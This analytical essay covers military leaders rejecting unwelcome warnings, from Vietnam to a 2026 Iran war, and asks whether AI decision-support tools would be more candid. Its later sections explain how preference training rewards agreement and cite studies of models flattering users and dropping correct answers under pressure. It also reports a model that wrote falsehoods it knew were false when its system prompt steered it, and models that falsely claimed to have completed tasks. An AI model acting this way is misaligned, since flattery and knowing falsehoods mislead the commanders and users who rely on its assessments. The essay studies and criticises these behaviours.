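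For much of 1967, the CIA and General Westmoreland's command in Saigon disputed the number of enemy forces in Vietnam. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, argued that the official count of about 300,000 was far too low, and that the total might be twice as high if it included part-time village militia. Westmoreland's command wanted to leave the militia out. The CIA gave way, and the joint estimate that November left them out of its total. Two months later the enemy attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive.

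Westmoreland's side had a reasonable argument that adding the militia to the count of regular soldiers could mislead, since many of the militia were poorly armed and rarely left their villages. But his deputy, General Abrams, cabled that a higher figure would lead the press to a gloomy conclusion after the command had projected success for months. George Carver, a senior CIA officer, inferred from the behaviour and private remarks of Westmoreland's officers that they were in effect under orders to stay below 300,000. Westmoreland denied setting any such ceiling. When he sued the broadcaster CBS over the matter in the 1980s, two of his former intelligence officers testified that he had resisted higher figures for political reasons. He dropped the case before a verdict. A higher count probably would not have predicted Tet, because the number of militia did not indicate when or where the enemy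 would attack.

General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, testified to the Senate in February 2003, a few weeks before the invasion of Iraq. A senator asked how many troops the United States would need to control the country after winning, and Shinseki said several hundred thousand. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that this was far too high. One of his reasons was that Iraq had no recent record of ethnic fighting like Bosnia's. He also said he found it hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war.

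The United States invaded Iraq with far fewer troops than Shinseki had suggested, and an insurgency followed. In 2006 General Abizaid, by then the regional commander, told the Senate that Shinseki had been right that more forces were needed at the start. Nobody can show that a larger force would have prevented the insurgency. Shinseki retired in June 2003 at the end of a normal four-year term, and newspapers had named his likely successor more than a year earlier, so the popular belief that the administration fired him for his answer is wrong. Other officers could still have drawn a lesson from the public rebuke.

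### Israel before October 2023

Israeli intelligence obtained a detailed Hamas plan for a mass assault on the towns and bases around Gaza more than a year before Hamas carried out such an attack on 7 October 2023. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. According to emails that the *New York Times* described, a colonel responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but thought the scenario imaginary, and advised waiting. Soldiers who monitored the border by camera said afterwards that their superiors had also dismissed their reports of unusual training. On 7 October the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

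Accounts differ on how much of this reached the prime minister. Military intelligence wrote to Benjamin Netanyahu in 2023 that Israel's enemies saw its domestic political crisis as an opportunity. His office says nobody warned him of an attack from Gaza, and that the security chiefs had assessed Hamas as deterred. The army's own inquiry, published in 2025, found that the military had believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

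On this evidence, the people who rejected the most specific warning were mostly intelligence and operations officers, who had no obvious political reason to do so. They believed that Hamas was deterred, so they could treat the plan as an aspiration and the exercise as a show. The warning was unwelcome because it contradicted that belief. A more approachable prime minister would not have helped if the warning never left the lower levels of the army.

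### Politicisation and the removals of 2025

Intelligence becomes politicised when political preferences shape an assessment or determine which assessment survives. A leader can politicise intelligence openly by ordering a change. Analysts can also do it without an order, if they learn which conclusions cause trouble and soften them in advance. This is harder to prove because the analysts may not admit it even to themselves.

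In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. The Trump administration had claimed the opposite when it invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy.

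The other dispute was about bomb damage. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessed that US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had set the country's nuclear programme back by months. President Trump had said that the strikes "obliterated" it, according to Newsmax's *Joint Chiefs Chair Warns of Prolonged Iran War* (2026). In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse.

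The sequence of events is on record in both cases, but the motive is an inference. That inference is stronger for the council, because the *New York Times* reported emails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff asked for changes to the Venezuela assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. Gabbard's office said she was working to end the politicisation of intelligence, implying that career officials had politicised it. In Kruse's case, officials cited only a loss of confidence, and Hegseth removed two admirals on the same day, neither of whom ran an intelligence agency.

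The administration also disputed the substance of the Iran assessment. Officials pointed out that it was preliminary and that the DIA itself had low confidence in it, and the CIA's director said other intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. A president could reasonably have doubted the DIA's figure. But removing the agency's head can affect later assessments whatever the reason, because analysts presumably learn from what happens to colleagues, as some of Milliken's office workers did.

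### Warnings before the 2026 Iran war

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's main military adviser, reportedly gave several warnings in the weeks before the war. Newsmax, citing the news site Axios, reported that he had told Trump and other officials that an attack could lead to a prolonged conflict. According to TAG24's *Trump lashes out at reports of top general's alarming concerns*, the *Washington Post* reported that he had also pointed to shortages of key weapons and limited support from allies.

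These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Trump called them "100% incorrect". He said Caine would rather avoid a war, like everyone else, but thought it would be "something easily won". A Joint Staff spokesperson supported neither version, saying only that the chairman confidentially gives civilian leaders a range of options and the risks of each.

Accounts also differ on how plainly Caine spoke to the president. For *Balancing act*, Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky (2026) interviewed ten current and former officials for CNN. Some said Caine was vocal inside the Pentagon about the scale of the operation and the likely US casualties, but more reserved with Trump. Sources familiar with his thinking said he wanted to keep his influence by avoiding the mistakes of General Mark Milley, an earlier chairman who had often clashed with Trump. One source said Caine was "pulling punches" at the White House.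 The Joint Staff denied it, and Caine's supporters said a chairman should offer military advice and leave policy to the president.

If the CNN account is right, both versions of Caine's advice could be sincere. One listener can hear a list of risks attached to workable options as a warning, while another hears it as a go-ahead, much as happened with the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. This is speculation, since no transcript is public.

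Trump went to war three days after the CNN story. In August Ynet's *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow* (2026) reported that Caine had privately warned the president's senior advisers that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's goals, while munitions were running down. Iran was still attacking US forces in late November, so the reported warning about a prolonged conflict has proved much more accurate than the prediction of an easy win. In the opinion column *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough*, O'Neill (2026) questions whether access to a president is worth keeping if it requires tempering advice. There is a case for Caine's approach, because a chairman whom the president has stopped consulting can't warn him about anything, but it only works if the president understands the warning.

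### What separated the accepted warning from the rejected ones

The table leaves out the two disputes of 2025, in which the officials were assessing something that had already happened.

| Warning | Who had asked? | What accepting it would have cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather, 5 June 1944 | Eisenhower | A day's delay | Eisenhower postponed |
| Carrier losses at Midway | Nobody; the result came up in a rehearsal | Reworking a plan already in hand | Ugaki reduced the losses |
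| More enemy fighters in Vietnam | Washington, for a joint estimate | The public story of progress | The estimate left the militia out of the total |
| Several hundred thousand troops for Iraq | A senator | A much larger deployment | Wolfowitz rejected it in public |
| Hamas's attack plan | Nobody | More troops near Gaza, and a new theory of Hamas | A colonel advised waiting |
| A long war with Iran (as reported) | Trump had asked for military options | Delaying or giving up the attack | Trump attacked |

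Precision does not explain which warning succeeded. The Hamas plan was far more specific than Shinseki's "several hundred thousand", but officers still set it aside. The quality of the evidence does not seem to explain it either, since Stagg's warning succeeded even though weather forecasting in 1944 was crude and his own teams disagreed.

The difficulty of accepting the warning may be a better explanation. Eisenhower could heed Stagg and still invade the next day, whereas Wolfowitz would have had to rethink the size of the war, and Westmoreland would have had to explain to the press why the enemy had apparently doubled. Eisenhower had also built the forecast into the decision beforehand, so Stagg did not have to interrupt anyone or appear to oppose the invasion. This fits Tost and colleagues' finding about cooperative advisers, though that finding may be weak evidence. Stagg also spoke to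 the person who would decide, while the Israeli analyst's warning stopped at a colonel.

These are guesses about what matters, because the set includes only one accepted warning. That warning was also unusual because it concerned the weather, which was not anyone's fault or policy. Eisenhower might have been much less receptive to a warning that his own plan of attack was bad.

### Famous warnings are mostly the ones that came true

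These cases are famous largely because something went badly wrong after a leader rejected a warning. Suppose commanders reject 100 warnings and 20 of them turn out to be right. Inquiries and historians will concentrate on those 20. Anyone who reads only their work will conclude that rejecting a warning is always a mistake, although the commanders were right four times out of five. They might still have been too dismissive, if the 20 mistakes did far more harm than acting on the 80 false alarms would have. Warnings that leaders accept can disappear from history too, because if a general calls off a doomed attack, there is no defeat to investigate and no proof that the attack would have failed.

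Eisenhower also received a famous warning that was wrong. About a week before the invasion, Air Chief Marshal Leigh-Mallory, who commanded its air forces, told him the American airborne landings would lose at least half their paratroopers. Leigh-Mallory was senior, expert and sincere, and was taking a risk by objecting so late. Eisenhower thought it over alone and went ahead. The losses on the way in were a small fraction of the forecast, and Leigh-Mallory later wrote to admit his mistake. If Eisenhower had heeded every serious warning, he would have been right about the weather but would have cancelled the airborne landings.

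## Would a machine be more candid than a subordinate?

Most of the reasons people give for staying silent do not apply to software. A decision-support system has no career that a general could end, and no colleagues who might stop cooperating with a troublemaker. It does not stop reporting because nobody acted on its last three reports. A fuel calculation involves none of the sympathy that made Dibble's students reluctant to tell a friend about a failed exam.

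Software can also give every rank the same answer. If a lieutenant and a general run the same simulation with the same data, they get the same odds, apart from random variation between runs. If the software also detected and displayed every serious flaw, the absence of a warning would be much more reassuring than silence from a supply officer who speaks up only half the time.

A headquarters can also check software directly for deference by asking it the same question twice, once with the general's opinion included and once without, and comparing the answers. This doesn't work with a colonel, who can't forget the general's opinion after hearing it.

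Software lacks the human motives for silence, but it may still agree with a commander because its training rewarded agreement or because people slanted the information they gave it.

### How training can reward agreement

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing. *“Digital yes-men”* (2025), an article from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, points out that human language tends to be affirming and to avoid confrontation. The model may therefore learn from this text some of the politeness that keeps staff officers quiet.

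Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. The standard formula for the reward model is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

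Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts people will choose each answer half the time. If answer a scores one point higher, the formula predicts they will choose it 73% of the time.

The formula has no term for accuracy. Suppose a planner writes that the general is confident about an attack and asks for an assessment. Answer a agrees with the general, and answer b warns that the attack will probably fail. If people comparing such pairs choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher than the warning, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6.

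The last step can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency. Developers normally use a setting called β to limit how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. In theory, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^((r(a) − r(b))/β). If β is 0.2, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds by nearly eight, so a model that originally agreed half the time would agree about 88% of the time.

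Real training does not quite reach this optimum, and the same arithmetic can favour candour. If the people choosing between answers know enough to prefer a correct warning 60% of the time, training will amplify that preference. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal proof by Shapira and others that preference training increases sycophancy when answers that endorse the user's beliefs tend to have higher learned rewards. Whether training favours candour or deference therefore depends heavily on whether people prefer answers that agree with them.

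*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people prefer sycophantic answers, at least when the subject is their own conduct. In two experiments, a total of 1,604 participants either read a model's response to an imaginary personal conflict or discussed one of their own with a model. They rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

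This pressure exists only in models trained on such preferences. A weather model or a supply calculation gets no reward for pleasing anyone. But a headquarters may well connect the two kinds of software. A simulation could give the attack a 45% chance of success, and a language model summarising the result for the general could describe it as "close to even odds".

### Do models agree more than people do?

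Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with human advisers. In the 2026 *Science* version, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more than humans did (50% in the 2025 preprint). On 3,027 general requests for advice, the human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time; in the preprint, the models' average was 47% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had voted that they had. In 51% of these cases, the models told the user that they were not at fault.

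The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. These writers had nothing to fear from the person asking, so the study compares the models with unusually candid people. A colonel whose next posting depends on the general might endorse the general's plans at least as often as the models endorsed users' actions. The finding therefore shows that the models were more agreeable than an outsider would be, but not that they were more agreeable than a subordinate.

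Personal conflicts also differ from forecasts in that they often have no provably correct answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites several 2025 studies in which the user was plainly wrong. In one, a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 64% of the time on average. In another, on medical and mathematical questions, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in about 15% of cases after the user disagreed.

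A model can reasonably move some way towards a user's view, since a general's confidence, for example, is evidence if it comes from decades of experience. However, Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Atwell and colleagues, which found that models move further towards users' beliefs than the rules of probability justify.

### How agreement creates false certainty

Batista and Griffiths argue that selected evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Someone forms a hypothesis from early evidence and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would supply new evidence drawn from the world as it is, and the person would gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies the kind of evidence one would expect if the hypothesis were true. A person who doesn't realise this will treat each new item as independent support and become more confident in the hypothesis.

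The proof shows that the exchange leaves the probability of each hypothesis unchanged when averaged over everyone who might start with different hypotheses. The group as a whole has therefore learned nothing, and people who began with a wrong belief have become surer of it.

Suppose the general thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy is about to leave the town. Reports of trucks heading west are twice as likely if the enemy is leaving, so three independent reports would raise the chance to 89%. But suppose the software searched hundreds of reports for ones that fitted the general's theory, and would have found three either way. The chance is still 50%, even though every report is true.

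To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and how confident they were. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. The 504 people who gave a final answer did best when the chatbot ignored their guesses:

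| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Had instructions to praise and validate the participant | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

The chatbot without special instructions also inflated people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. It may not have been flattering anyone, but responding to a guess with examples that fit it, as is common, inflates confidence just as much. The chatbot that praised people did no worse than the default one, which suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than a warm tone.

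Each group had only about 100 people, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. More people also dropped out of the random-number group, and those who stayed may have been more persistent. But the gap between 29.5% and 5.9% is too large to dismiss. Sequences chosen to contradict the guess worked only about half as well as random ones, so a machine that contradicts everything the general proposes may be a poor substitute for one that ignores what the general wants.

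### The general's wording

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much the phrasing of a request affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten matching statements. Some were plain assertions, others began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and others attributed the view to "the user". Three models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered all 440 prompts, and two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

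Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the scale. Sycophancy also increased when users were more certain and when they presented the view as their own. These results suggest that "How likely is the attack to succeed?" should get a more independent answer than "I am convinced that the attack will succeed".

The experiment was limited to single exchanges on subjects without a clear correct answer, according to *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary of the work. The two graders also differed considerably in how harshly they scored. Still, the result is awkward for military planning, because staff documents usually state what the commander intends. Even if a planner phrases a request as a neutral question, the attached documents can make the commander's preference obvious.

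Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a similar effect in a much larger set of 106 models. The experiment used 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to accept, and counted how often models said yes when asked if one option was better. Each option took its turn as the user's favourite, so a model's own leaning towards one name cancelled out. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. (This matches the figure from Dubois and colleagues only by coincidence, since one measures how often models agreed and the other how sycophantic their answers were.)

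In Parikh's tests, newer models' resistance to pressure depended on the user's wording. In most of the model families tested, recent versions agreed less often when the user asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often with the "right?" version but 48 points more often after "I've settled on it", although both show what the user wants. Many newer models also agreed more when the user sounded unsure and ended with "maybe?". A headquarters that tested its software with only one kind of leading question could therefore wrongly conclude that the software was independent.

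Parikh also tested successive training stages of several openly published models, and the results fit the account of preference training. In one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a settled choice rose from 19 to 42 points after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

A model's agreement is easier to excuse for the decisions in Parikh's experiment than it would be in a headquarters. If someone has settled on Luna as a name for their cat, that is a fairly good reason to think Luna is the better name for it. A general's decision to attack is much weaker evidence about whether the enemy will hold the town.

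### Are current models still sycophantic?

Developers have reduced sycophancy, so results for models from 2024 and 2025 probably overstate the problem in newer ones. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o considerably more sycophantic than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released in September, describes about 4,100 test sessions per model. In each, an AI investigator tried to provoke bad behaviour in a simulated scenario and an AI judge scored the results. The new model was less sycophantic than earlier releases and less likely to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" behaviour, meaning an excessively discouraging,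 dismissive or moralising tone. A commander would soon learn to discount such a system, as they might an officer who opposes everything.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations. According to figures quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, an automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because the rate varies so much between subjects, a low average is weak evidence about a subject nobody has measured separately.

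None of these figures concerns military planning, and none of the experiments varied the user's rank. A model might defer more to someone who identifies as a general, or it might answer more bluntly because a general's question is serious. A military version of a model may also behave differently from the public one, because its operators can give it their own instructions and documents.

### Warnings about flattery in military AI

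Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophancy would harm armed forces by strengthening officers' existing biases in the short term and leading the organisation to trust its systems too much in the long term. Kwik does not expect designers ever to eliminate the problem, and so recommends training users as well as improving models.

The Asser Institute illustrates Kwik's argument with a system that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. For sycophancy to cause this error, the system would need some sign of what the officer hoped to hear, such as a request to "confirm that the building is clear". If the system had no recent information about the building, its answer could be just as deadly, but making the model less sycophantic would not fix it.

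Kwik's work is theoretical, but *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), has raised the same concern. In June 2026 it called AI sycophancy a "severe threat", as Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The newspaper attributed the problem to training methods and human feedback. It warned that models could confirm choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, making miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely. The warning does not show that sycophancy has affected any Chinese operation.

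Some people have speculated that flattering AI forecasts encouraged the United States to go to war with Iran in 2026. *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, a blog post that Marcus calls a "hot take", starts from a remark he overheard from a diplomat, who assumed that the US had used AI in its strategy. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, offers sycophancy as one of three reasons why any AI advice might have been poor. He says it is not difficult to imagine senior officials succumbing to it, but gives no example of a flattering forecast or of anyone who relied on one.

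The public evidence gives little support to the idea that a flattering AI forecast led President Trump to attack Iran. Maven and Claude were reportedly used to find and rank targets and to assess strikes, not to predict whether Iran's government would fall. Human advisers reportedly warned Trump of a long conflict, and he attacked anyway. A flattering forecast could have existed in secret, but his decision can be explained without one.

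### Accurate summaries of false reports

A model that does not flatter can still give a commander false comfort if its information is false. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that this is likely in China because of President Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers. In 2022 Xi appointed six members to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and by January 2026 five of them were gone.

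Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear, exaggerating how ready their units are and how well exercises went. Those reports then become data for the systems that are supposed to correct human misjudgement. The leader gets the same falsehoods back, and they look more objective because they come from a machine.

The danger depends on where a system gets its information. Decision-support tools that use readiness assessments, supply figures or personnel records are directly exposed. Systems that track submarines or identify targets from images are much less exposed because they rely mainly on sensors, and a colonel can't change what a satellite photograph shows by signing a false report. Sensors have other weaknesses, such as being fooled by enemy decoys.

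Most plans need both kinds of information. Suppose the software that assesses the attack on the town locates the enemy's guns from drone footage but takes the number of working tanks from the brigade's reports. If the brigade reports that 90 of its 100 tanks are ready, but only 60 will start, the estimate of 45% is too high, even though the software calculated it correctly and reported it plainly. This can happen without a purge, as it has in the US Army, where officers have inflated readiness reports.

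Lim drew on more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, and used Chinese keywords to narrow these to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim then searched the full texts for combinations of words and nearby phrases. For instance, an article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human.

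The number of articles affirming human authority over AI-enabled operations grew 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, and those linking it to command roughly tripled. The newspaper therefore made the point more often mainly because it wrote more about the subject.

More interestingly, Lim found no article suggesting that officers under political pressure might corrupt the data that military AI uses, even though the paper wrote increasingly about both data quality and falsification. About 340 articles linked AI to the quality of its data, and the yearly number rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Searches with several other sets of words found only discussions of civilian statistics, enemy manipulation and technical faults.

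Keyword searches show how often words occur together, so they can miss an argument that a cautious author made indirectly. Lim also stresses that *PLA Daily* is an official publication, so it can't reveal what officers privately believe. Officers may not have noticed the connection, or they may see it and be unable to print it. Lim thinks even the second possibility is bad, because an army can't openly work on a problem it can't name.

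The counts also can't establish the central claim that the purges have corrupted the reports. That claim rests on reasoning about incentives and on some indirect evidence, including disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The regulations strongly suggest that these practices have occurred, but they don't show whether the purges made them more common or whether false reports have reached any particular AI system.

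### Can AI make up for weak officers?

Chinese leaders may instead hope that AI will compensate for their officers' failings. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They conclude that decision-support systems are particularly important to the PLA because it sees them as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The requests included software to predict how events would develop, and at least one tool to help operational commanders plan responses to major international events.

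According to Lim, the same three researchers argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim calls this the substitution thesis and finds almost no support for it in *PLA Daily*, which consistently describes AI as an assistant to experienced commanders. The two findings are compatible because an army can buy software for a purpose that its newspaper would not endorse. Many of the requests were for small projects with deadlines of three to six months, so they are better evidence of what the PLA wants to try than of what it has.

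The requests and newspaper articles cannot show whether substitution would work, but for some tasks it plausibly would. In the DASH-3 experiment, the best software produced workable plans far more often than operators who were outside their normal training. Such software would help an army short of experienced planners. Software could also help a leader who distrusts official reports. If a brigade claims to have 90 working tanks but imagery from its last three exercises never shows more than 60, a system that compares the two could expose the exaggeration.

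Lim's argument is strongest where no independent check exists. Sensors can count tanks, but they are much worse at showing whether crews are well trained or whether a battalion commander will act without orders. A leader has to learn those things from people, and purges may make them less honest. Replacing subordinates with machines is therefore more promising for finding targets than for judging whether one's own army is ready for war.

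### Who chooses the prompt and the settings?

Somebody also has to decide what to ask the software and which assumptions to give it. That person is usually a subordinate, with the same reasons to please the general as any other staff officer.

Suppose the simulation gives the attack a 60% chance if enemy reinforcements take two days to arrive and a 30% chance if they take one. If the two are equally likely, the overall chance is 45%. A planner who enters two days as a fixed assumption will get 60%. The planner could raise the figure further by defining success as reaching the town rather than reaching and holding it. The software would calculate each figure correctly from its inputs, but the general may see only the percentage.

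A planner can also turn an unwelcome assessment into a welcome one without changing any assumptions, by repeating the simulation and presenting only the best results. Suppose the attack succeeds in 45% of simulated battles in the long run, and the planner runs five batches of 20 battles each. Because results vary by chance, the best of the five batches will show a success rate of about 58% on average.

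Planners can skew a model's result towards a commander's expectations without being dishonest, because people tend to check results that surprise them and accept those that do not. If the general has been talking about a 70% chance all week, a planner who gets 45% will look for a mistake in the inputs and may well find one, because every model contains doubtful assumptions. A planner who gets 70% will probably accept it without checking. In the Midway war game, according to the disputed account, Ugaki had to change the result after the dice had fallen, which a planner can avoid by adjusting the inputs first.

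The wording of a question can affect a language model's answer even when it doesn't reveal what the user wants. In Parikh's tests, models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" an average of 48% of the time when the prompt named only Luna. The average was 31% when the prompt named both options and 71% when the user asked "Should I go with Luna?" A staff officer who asks "Should we attack?" may therefore get a more encouraging answer than one who asks whether attacking is better than waiting.

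The organisation that runs a model can also influence it through the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user often can't see. An instruction to "support the commander's intent" might seem harmless to the contractor who wrote it, but could discourage the model from questioning the plan.

Anthropic's September results suggest that such instructions can override what a model would otherwise answer. One test elicits a model's beliefs, then measures how often it contradicts them under pressure from the user or the system prompt. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than other recent Claude models, mainly because it more readily wrote falsehoods when the system prompt steered it towards them. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but judged them "low-harm". These claims included stories about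 a faked moon landing and pyramids built by aliens, so the result may not carry over to a casualty forecast, which a model should recognise as serious. But the same model had become less sycophantic towards users, so a headquarters can't assume that a model that flatters less will also resist slanted instructions.

A human analyst can object to a slanted question, as Sam Adams did when Westmoreland's command wanted to leave the militia out of its count of enemy forces. Software told to count only regular units would have produced a total that suited the command and was correct under those instructions. A language model might add a note that the count left out the militia, but whoever prepared the briefing could delete that note.

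## How far should a commander believe an unwelcome probability?

Commanders are sometimes right to reject an unwelcome assessment, because machines raise false alarms. The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, so an American attack was conceivable. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, says that Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. He reported a false alarm instead, and NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* confirms that the satellite system had malfunctioned.

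Petrov called his judgement that the alarm was false partly a gut feeling, but Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* also gives his reasons. He expected a real first strike to be a barrage, because the five missiles reported could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also doubted the satellite technology. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual, although it could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

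Petrov's decision is famous because the alarm was false, so it can't show that officers should generally distrust alarms. His reasons are more useful than his conclusion. He considered how likely an attack was in the first place, whether the warning looked like a real attack, how often the system made mistakes and whether a separate source confirmed the attack.

### Base rates and false alarms

How often an event happens before anyone considers the particular evidence is its base rate. Suppose 5% of a certain kind of operation end in disaster. A system gives a warning before 80% of the disasters, and also before 10% of the operations that turn out fine. In 1,000 operations, the results would be:

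| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No disaster | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings come before a disaster, so a warning means about a 30% chance of one. A general who knows that the system catches 80% of disasters could easily think a warning means an 80% chance. If there is no warning, the chance of disaster is 10 in 865, or about 1%.

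About seven in ten of this system's warnings are false alarms, and after a few of them the staff may start to ignore it. That would be a mistake, because disaster is still six times as likely after a warning as before it. The system's silence is also useful if the system is not sycophantic. If it had picked up the general's enthusiasm and warned before only 40% of disasters, the chance of disaster after silence would rise to about 3%.

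When disasters are rare, reducing false alarms makes a warning more reliable than catching more disasters does. If the system caught every disaster but raised as many false alarms as before, the chance of disaster after a warning would be 34%. If it still caught 80% of disasters but gave false alarms for only 2% of safe operations, that chance would be 68%.

A second opinion also helps if it comes from a system that makes its mistakes independently of the first. If that system has the same error rates and also gives a warning, the estimated chance of disaster rises from 30% to 77%. But two systems that read the same supply reports will share any error in those reports, so the second warning might add almost nothing. Ground radar was valuable to Petrov because it did not depend on the satellites.

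### The 60% line

A 30% chance of disaster might be a good reason to stop or an acceptable risk, depending on what is at stake. Whether to attack the town also depends on the stakes. The staff puts the chance of success at 70%, and the software's estimate is 45%.

Suppose success is worth 100 points to the general, failure is worth −150, and staying put is worth zero. If p is the chance of success, attacking is worth 100p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 150/250, or 60%. The attack is therefore worth 25 points at the staff's estimate of 70%, and −37.5 at the software's 45%.

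The disagreement matters because the two estimates fall on either side of the 60% line. If the staff had said 90% and the software 65%, the gap would be just as wide, but the general should attack either way. A headquarters with little time to investigate disagreements should therefore start with those that would change the decision.

The general also has to decide how much weight to give each estimate. Giving the software's estimate 40% of the weight and the staff's the other 60% produces a combined probability of exactly 60%, the threshold for attacking. If the software deserves more than 40% of the weight, the general should call off the attack. Weighting the two equally gives 57.5%, just below the threshold. A general who discounted the software as heavily as people discounted advice in See and colleagues' coin-jar experiment would attack.

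The chance of success needed to justify an attack is lower if waiting would also do harm. If waiting would let the enemy reinforce the town, and the general values that outcome at −50, then attacking is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 40%. The general could then fully accept the software's 45% forecast and still attack. Overriding the software's advice to wait would not necessarily mean that the general disbelieved its forecast.

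Nobody can put exact numbers on lives and ground, and the points here only illustrate the reasoning. But a general who says that 45% is too low has some threshold in mind, and the staff can ask roughly what it is.

### What "a fair chance" meant

A commander can't compare a forecast with a threshold for action if the forecast is too vague. In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. The reviewers thought the chance of success was about 30%, but the Chiefs' report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs that April, collapsed within three days.

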